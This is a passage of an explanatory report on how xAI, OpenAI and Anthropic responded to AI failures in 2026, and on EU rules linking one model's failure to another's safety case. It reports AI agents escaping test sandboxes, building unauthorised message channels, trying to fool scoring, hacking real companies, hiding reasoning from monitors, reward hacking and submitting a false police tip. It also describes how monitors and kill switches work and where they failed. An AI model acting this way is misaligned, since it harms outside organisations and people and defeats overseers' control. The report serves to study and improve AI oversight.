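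xAI changed its other products after contact with Ofcom, the UK regulator. In January, it blocked users of standalone Grok from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images with standalone Grok. It also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom credits all of these changes to its engagement with the company.

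The restriction on Ani is the clearest spillover in the case, because companion chatbots are a different product from the image tool and nobody had blamed them for the pictures. But xAI made the change for the UK after pressure from the regulator Ofcom, which had said it could not fully investigate the service.

While gathering evidence on Grok, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check, and X fixed the fault. It was unrelated to how people had been using Grok, so X might have left it in place for much longer if the image failure had not led Ofcom to investigate.

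### A missed lesson or a product choice

One explanation is that xAI applied the lessons of each failure only to the part of Grok that had failed. All three incidents involved Grok posting on X, where a bad output reaches an audience immediately. After July, xAI screened Grok's posts for hate speech. If its engineers had concluded that anything Grok publishes needs screening, they could have screened its pictures too before December. The risks that X's reports left unassessed also support this explanation, especially after the Commission's questions in September.

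The other explanation is that there was little to learn from the text failures. xAI said that an employee broke the rules in May and that old code caused the July failure. On this view, the image tool did roughly what the company wanted. The 35 attorneys general called explicit content in Grok "a feature, not a bug" in a letter summarised in Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Vergnolle agrees that the lack of guardrails was no accident.

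The lawsuits add less support for this than you would expect from their number, because Virginia and Oregon rely heavily on the same news reports as everyone else. The company's conduct is better evidence. From the start, the company advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject, and its parent later listed the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as risks for investors.

Still, xAI may have wanted to sell explicit pictures of invented adults and failed to consider that customers would use the tool to undress real people, such as their classmates, in photographs. Its later response is harder to attribute to oversight, because the harm was obvious by January and the company's early restriction left the tool available to anyone who paid.

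A deliberate choice seems to explain more of the image failure, while a missed lesson seems to explain more of what went wrong between May and July. If so, better communication between xAI's teams would have done little to prevent the image failure. Someone would have needed the authority to delay the tool and a reason to do so.

Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment:

- Test records from before December 2025. If staff had shown that the tool would undress real people and managers launched it anyway, that was a choice. If nobody tried, a missed lesson becomes more likely.
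- The history of the safeguards. Vergnolle writes that xAI removed them or never built them, and the two possibilities are very different. Removing a working filter takes a decision, whereas a filter can be missing because nobody thought of it.
- The dates and approvals of the permissive prompt lines. GitHub keeps a history of edits, so outsiders may be able to date them, but only internal records would show who approved them and what the reviewers discussed.
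- Versions of xAI's safety framework from before and after January 2026. A new requirement to test every image or video tool for sexualised edits of real people would suggest that the company had drawn a general lesson.
- Restrictions in countries where no regulator is pressing. xAI said in January that it blocks sexualised images of real people where they are illegal. If Ani's limits stay confined to the UK, that would suggest xAI is complying with local demands and has not changed its mind about the product.

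Ofcom has used its legal powers to obtain information on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, so any provisional decision it issues may settle part of this. The state lawsuits could reveal more, because they name the AI company as well as X.

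## OpenAI's response to the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Some of the models, without being told to, left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

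OpenAI stopped work even on models that had played no part in the break-in. This was a much broader response than xAI's after Grok's failures, which was mostly to repair the part that had failed. OpenAI also gave dates for many of its steps, so outsiders can trace them. On 7 August, however, it announced that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI cites both the break-in and this announcement as reasons for its changes, which makes it hard to tell how much the break-in alone led to.

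### Which models took part

An internal research model did most of the damage. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser). Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. Customers could already use Sol, but OpenAI ran these agents with fewer safeguards than customers get.

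Astra took no part in the break-in, so it counts as a sibling line. But on 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on another unreleased research model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that this model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. The company therefore had some reason to worry about Astra's family before it had finished measuring what Astra could do.

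METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked part of this account. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

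The researchers did not examine OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs, which were outside their scope, and they published their report without having seen OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, though METR wrote that it had flagged any important removals. There is therefore little evidence of what changed afterwards besides OpenAI's own statements.

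OpenAI called the search for ready-made solutions a primary driver of the agents' behavior, whereas METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have helped much. Both organizations trace the trouble to tasks that may have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

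OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally set up unauthorised ways of communicating during the training of some of its models, including the one mainly responsible for the break-in. The fault is therefore partly a general one, and a model that had never been given the hacking test could have learned the same behaviour.

### Safeguards and warnings that did not travel

OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, before the break-in, it had not extended the protections in its customer products to all internal evaluations. Those protections include standing instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests and an optional second model that reviews risky actions.

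OpenAI had switched off some of these safeguards on purpose, because a test of maximum hacking ability is useless if a filter blocks the hacking. That doesn't apply to monitoring. Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it and alert staff without making the model any worse at the test. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

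OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the recorded activity in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI tested the monitors on the same incident it had used to improve their ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

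The other failure was in how OpenAI handled warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message channel and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test that later led to the break-in. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the agents had built a message channel, or what the messages meant.

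OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July, and a day later agents were back on the internet.

This was an almost purely local fix. OpenAI competently repaired a server, but the problem was also in the models. The delay may have made the models worse, because the research model went through training during the weeks when agents could use the improvised channels, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced such behaviour. OpenAI has admitted the lapse and said when it happened, which makes it a documented case of the blocked safety information that Barkett and colleagues warned about.

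### How the shutdown spread

OpenAI began with the failed test and the model behind most of the attack, then moved outward.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The hacking test, and at first all outgoing network access from the research system that ran it | Any model using that system |
| Immediately after the incident | Work in research clusters that could run code or use internet-connected tools | Frontier models (the most capable ones) |
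| By 23 July | All work with the main research model's family | That family; OpenAI found and shut down one leftover version on 29 July |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main research model and its derivatives | Models built from it |
| Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Apparently future versions of Astra |

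The decision to stop the derivatives is the easiest to explain. A model built from the one responsible may behave the same way, so OpenAI had good reason to act before any of them caused problems. OpenAI had decided to shut down the whole family but still missed one version for six days, because a complete shutdown requires knowing everywhere a model is running.

The pause on running code was much broader, since it applied to frontier models regardless of family. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each piece of work before allowing it to resume. Some could go ahead under the new controls, but a significant number had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems.

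The two-week pause held up models that OpenAI planned to sell. The company did not give the dates of the pause, which makes the cause harder to work out. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This meant nobody had to persuade each team separately. By contrast, there is no sign that xAI held back its image tool after the text failures.

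### What kept running

OpenAI said the incident did not affect customers' data or the functions and availability of its products. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale even though Sol agents had taken part in the break-in.

OpenAI defends keeping Sol available on the grounds that the customer version has protections the test lacked. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise surrounding systems during the hacking test. With the instructions and software that customers get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran on its own product.

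OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to see how its models behaved under the new safeguards. It gave priority to safety and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) in the move to the secure systems. This suggests that the pauses had also interrupted some safety research. If so, the incident briefly hindered work on preventing similar incidents.

### What the monitoring costs

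The August post gives a rare estimate of how much computing power safety monitoring takes. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with lightweight detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which need more computing power. The company estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

The 20% figure applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing power, and the share varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI was already doing a good deal of monitoring before July, so some of the 20% is not new. The company gave no earlier figure, so the size of the increase is unknown.

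OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures for the staff moved, the cost or the delays, so it is fairly clear that spending rose, but not by how much.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it extended misalignment monitoring, which looks for a model acting against its developer's intentions, to all customer use in which Astra works with tools. OpenAI had already expanded this monitoring for research, which its product safeguards had not covered in July. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the customer system as parallel to the internal one and its computing requirements as significant.

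### New conditions for training and use

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, mainly large training runs and its own staff's use of frontier models. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rule is based on capability rather than model family, it covers a new family at that level from the first day, even if the team building it doesn't know about the message channel.

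OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and evaluations, and reserved its tightest security for work involving Astra or hacking. It also added an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before staff could use it internally. This was a meaningful addition because, at many developers, internal use is the stage outsiders know least about.

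OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets nearby to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its job. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in 56% of trials when it ran without its product safeguards, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI applied the lesson when testing a sibling model, but weaker evidence that the incident made Astra safer, because OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects.

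OpenAI had just made reading models' reasoning a condition of training, but according to the September safety overview, the reasoning of its next model, Astra, is harder to read. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen this mostly in tests that ask for evasion, and Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

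### Who can stop a run

The May and June warnings failed because nobody had decided what such a warning meant or who had to act on it. OpenAI responded by adding a common procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. The procedure will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

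Under one new rule, the system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff had instead needed a reason to stop the test.

An unplanned incident soon tested the procedure. On 20 September a research model in training got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run went on for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI then found other cases of outside contact whose seriousness the monitors had underrated. In some, reviewers or software had taken an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for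 as a sign that it had made no outside contact.

The monitoring worked on an incident it had not been tuned for, at least in the main case, but the human procedure was slow. In early July, the tests had restarted within two days. This time, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and decided not to put the model involved back into training.

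In November OpenAI reduced research teams' control over whether their jobs could run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that research jobs must check with before a model can produce output. Once someone decides to stop a job, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked. OpenAI put this check in the layer that runs the models because research teams write their own code and change it often. Every research job involving agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are under control.

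### The break-in or Astra

Some of this response might have happened anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades models by how dangerous their abilities are. The top level for hacking, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated High, one level below Critical. The April 2025 version of the framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it.

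On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the existing framework required the slowdown. OpenAI would probably have imposed these restrictions in some form even if no model had ever left its test environment. The break-in may have made them quicker to apply, since engineers had been tightening the research systems for more than two weeks.

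The Astra finding can't have caused the July shutdowns. OpenAI reached that finding on 6 August, from evaluations of the previous few days, after it had stopped the research family, its derivatives and the code-running work.

The monitoring rule for models at Sol's level also looks like a result of the break-in. Sol was not Critical, so the old framework's rule on development did not apply to it. OpenAI describes the broader monitoring of Astra as an extra requirement added after 7 August. I think this explanation is likely rather than certain, because a developer that suspects one model of being Critical might well tighten the rules one level below anyway.

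The two-week pause is harder to attribute to one event. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as background to it. On 1 September it said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and served to harden the training systems, as one would do after a break-out. Without the dates, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the pause began before the Astra finding. The largest run seems to have been for future versions of Astra, so the finding probably explains at least part of why that run waited longest.

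The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's position that the measures were part of a general tightening as models improve, not solely a response to the breach. Many of the alignment methods OpenAI now applies more widely were indeed in development well before July. This explanation is also more flattering to OpenAI than saying it acted because it lost control of a model, though both can be true. Competitors do not provide a clean comparison group, because Anthropic found in a similar review that summer that its own models had breached real systems.

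I think the break-in caused the July pauses and most of the new monitoring, while the Astra finding caused the extra restrictions on Astra. The public record does not show how much each contributed to the longest delays.

### The rewritten framework and the November statement

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. The rewrite matters because OpenAI first set out many of its new rules in blog posts, which it can drop more quietly than rules in the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework that would codify this.

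OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest account of the new system. The system divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It had described the offline training environments a month earlier in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

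These rules apply to whole stages of development, so they no longer depend on which model caused the trouble in July. The sign-off is the weak point because OpenAI didn't specify which decisions will reach its reviewers. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, "may" review the decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The releases give some idea of how much the gates restrict OpenAI. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after warning that it might be Critical. By then OpenAI had confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a finished or nearly finished model is better evidence that a gate works than a policy document is, though OpenAI did not say which standard the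 model had missed. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed soon after and was out by mid-November.

### Alabama's subpoena and California's lawsuit

Legal pressure came too late to explain OpenAI's main changes. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena over what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI had announced its pauses and its monitoring rule six days earlier.

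California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's statement on managing frontier risk followed two days later. The suit may have affected the statement's timing or tone, but OpenAI had already announced safety cases, offline training and Control Room. Fear of a lawsuit may have influenced those earlier measures, since OpenAI's lawyers could foresee one from the day the company linked its models to the break-in, and outside counsel took part in the response.

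The warnings of May and June bear on the question of foreseeability. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. If the case gets far enough for the state to demand internal documents, they could show what the team that saw the agents' messages in May wrote down, whom it told, and when the two-week pause took place.

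## Anthropic's suspension of internet access for all internal tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar incidents and found that Claude models had also broken into outside organisations' systems. On 9 October, after finding milder misbehaviour on ordinary websites as well, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

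The suspension covers every Claude model in Anthropic's internal tests, including models with no recorded incident. This broad response followed Anthropic's own failures, but it may also be due partly to OpenAI's incident, which prompted Anthropic's search.

### What the Claude models did

Anthropic's models include the small Haiku, the larger Opus, and Mythos, which some partners can use without the usual safeguards against hacking. The company also has unreleased research models. The table combines the cases in its reports of 30 July and 9 September with those from its October report, as Search Engine Journal summarised them.

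| Model | What it did | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems during a hacking exercise | 9 September |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | 30 July |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems; in other tasks, got round a fee for public data | 30 July, 9 October |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | 30 July |
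| Mythos Preview | Used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server | 9 October |
| Haiku 4.5 | Submitted forms it should not have, including a false tip to the police | 9 October |
| Opus 5 | Got round a limit on a web tool | 9 October |
| Unreleased research model | Submitted a real government form | 9 October |

The two research models may be the same one, so the total is seven or eight.

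All four break-ins happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Claude came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Like OpenAI's models, it was running without the safeguards that customers get.

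The October cases came from more ordinary work on the web and seem to involve two faults. Mythos Preview worked around an error from a university's analysis tool. Haiku 4.5 appears more careless, since in one test it had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

### How the search and the cut-off widened

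Anthropic first reviewed cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection, the kind in which OpenAI's problem had occurred. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs.

Anthropic then paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments used to train unreleased models for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. Most of that training had resumed by that date, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

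The AI agents that did the first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering material for METR, the evaluator that had also examined OpenAI's break-in. The missed transcripts contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found nothing else as severe.

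The review later expanded to tests that deliberately use the live web and to Anthropic's own use of Claude, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. This brought the milder cases to light. Until then, the company had cut off live access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, Search Engine Journal reported. The October cut-off covers all internal evaluations and has no fixed end date. It lasts until Anthropic itself confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

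### Why Anthropic came to see a general fault

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If so, two local fixes, closing the connection and checking the partner's test environments, would have solved most of the problem. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

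The new diagnosis is based largely on resampling, in which researchers re-ran each model from chosen points in its transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it could see. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that it was not, the model wrote more often that its actions might be harmful but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

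The research model had stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic had cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. In most of the re-runs, however, the model continued its attack.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

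Anthropic grouped these faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Its system cards for earlier models had described milder forms of both. The variation between models is a good argument for cutting off internet access. Clearer instructions about authorisation would help with Opus 4.7 but might do little for Mythos 5, whereas neither model can attack a real website without a connection.

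Anthropic traces part of the problem to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its training reward without doing the task. Some training environments are easy to cheat or impossible to solve honestly, so a model trained in them can learn to work around obstacles. To test this, the company deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments with known flaws of this kind. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

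The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they caused these incidents, because Anthropic trained the model only on flawed environments. In its normal training mix, a check in the spring had flagged just over 10% of environments, for problems that included simple misconfiguration. Flawed environments also explain biased reasoning less well than they explain recklessness. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

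### What changed for the other models

Anthropic built a classifier (a small model that sorts inputs into categories) to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) compared it with OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts. Anthropic's classifier acts sooner, which matters when a model can do damage within minutes.

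In August, Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. By October, it had blocking tools running in most evaluations and most internal use of its frontier models as agents. These measures apply to whatever model someone is running, so Anthropic's other model families get them without their teams having to decide anything.

The change to training may last longer. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is extending its alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use, and is fixing or removing environments that reward models for getting round restrictions on their tools. Anthropic would train future Claude models differently because of what earlier ones did. This could help, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment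 environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

Anthropic also changed the terms for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organisations must check that the test environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, and state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch. They should instruct the model not to use the internet rather than tell it that there is no internet access, which was false in all four break-ins.

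Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every October case when the company tested them, but this was a test on known cases, like OpenAI's replay of its own break-in. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. This also casts some doubt on the scan of 481 million transcripts, because Claude did the second-stage review.

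Most of the figures Anthropic gave measure coverage rather than the resources used. The main exception is the roughly 150 product engineers it moved to security, reliability and privacy work, whom Fortune mentioned alongside the new classifier. That move began in April, before anyone had found the incidents, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April, because it was producing them faster than it could vet them. Both steps began too early to be a response to the July findings.

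The April work is more useful as an example of a safeguard that was not applied everywhere. Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but later admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could use.

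### How much came from OpenAI's incident

Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and the dates are consistent with this. Without the disclosure, the review would probably have started later. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report by then, and neither had detected anything.

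It is hard to say how much later Anthropic would have reviewed its records without OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. That report alone might have prompted Anthropic to search its records, in which case OpenAI's disclosure brought the review forward by only a couple of weeks. But the institute may have been looking harder because of OpenAI's disclosure.

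The later measures have more mixed origins. Claude had used an open connection in the break-ins, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with showing that it should strengthen the environments themselves. The rules about what prompts must spell out and the October cut-off come from Anthropic's own cases. OpenAI's failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to start looking in July, but most of the extent of Anthropic's response is explained by what it found.

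This also makes the two companies poor comparison groups for each other. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described both companies as pausing some training and slowing some releases, though neither was stopping development.

Government pressure came too late to have prompted the review. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its third report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

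### The false police tip

Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the tip form with an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police department's safeguards flagged the tip as spam, and the tip never reached the department's crime centre.

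Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 8 October after finishing its technical checks, according to ITmedia. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The order of the search probably explains much of the delay. Anthropic started with tests in which any internet traffic was a sign of trouble, but Haiku was supposed to be on the web. The September scan included many tests unrelated to hacking, but Anthropic reported only that it had found no other case as severe as the break-ins or worse. A bogus form would be less severe than the break-ins, so that summary would not mention it even if the scan covered it. Starting with the worst cases was reasonable, but the police did not hear about a false tip in a murder case until 82 days after Haiku sent it.

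Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR, so outside scrutiny had already helped once. Its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. This should be a much deeper check than the six days METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI, though its stated subject is the incidents, not whether the repairs work.

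### Testing without the internet

Cutting off internet access makes tests less realistic. Developers normally run public tests of web search on the live internet, and Anthropic has dropped some of these and moved others offline. It has not announced any change to web access in its customer products, so customers may use Claude on live websites that Anthropic no longer lets it visit in internal tests.

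When Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave on a real network. A ban on live internet access leaves Anthropic more dependent on tests of this kind.

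The effect on releases is less clear than the effect on testing. Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. The 30% figure doesn't show whether a bad result can delay a release, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were already in production when Anthropic published it. A later model's system card could settle this if Anthropic reported in it that it had delayed or retrained the model after a poor result on the exercise.

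## Rules that tie one model's failure to the safety case for another

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves how far to look beyond the models that had failed. The most detailed rules come from the European Union. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a developer must reconsider one model because of problems with another.

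The Safety and Security chapter is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed it.

Before releasing a model, the developer assesses at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

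### Relying on a model that has already passed

A developer can do less safety work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, so a model can meet this standard for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

The reference model must have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

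1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all the relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the two, for example in their safeguards or behaviour, that could materially raise the risk.

A developer that relies on a reference model doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. It still has to run its own tests, although it can reuse earlier results that remain valid.

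The exception for older models looks generous. GPT-4o was on sale well before July 2025, so it met that condition without a full assessment under the Code. The April flattery episode might still disqualify it as a reference model for manipulation risk, but OpenAI would make the initial judgment.

### When the reference model fails

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every step it skipped for the dependent model. The Code does not require the developer to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime, unless that model's own risks are no longer acceptable.

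Under a separate rule, which can apply sooner, a developer must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its safety case for the model has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss "involving the model or a similar model". When it updates the report, the developer must also repeat the full risk assessment within a "reasonable amount of time".

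An incident in a similar model can require the developer to update its report, but whether every such incident does is debatable. A developer could argue that a minor near miss in a similar model doesn't weaken its own safety case. The list of examples suggests a stricter reading, since it has no exception for minor cases. By contrast, the rule on reviewing the developer's whole safety framework mentions only incidents that are likely to indicate an unacceptable risk in at least one of its models.

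A "similar" model is one with materially similar abilities, tendencies and access to tools, whoever built it. A break-in by a competitor's model can therefore count. Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure is roughly what the rule would call for. But the definition can exclude a developer's own products. An image generator that runs on the same servers as a failed coding agent is probably not similar to it, even if the servers caused the failure.

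### An invented pair of models

Suppose a developer releases a large model, Alder, after a full assessment. Three months later it releases Birch, a smaller model trained partly on Alder's answers. Birch scores lower than Alder on the cyberattack benchmarks (55 versus 62) but higher on manipulation (48 versus 41).

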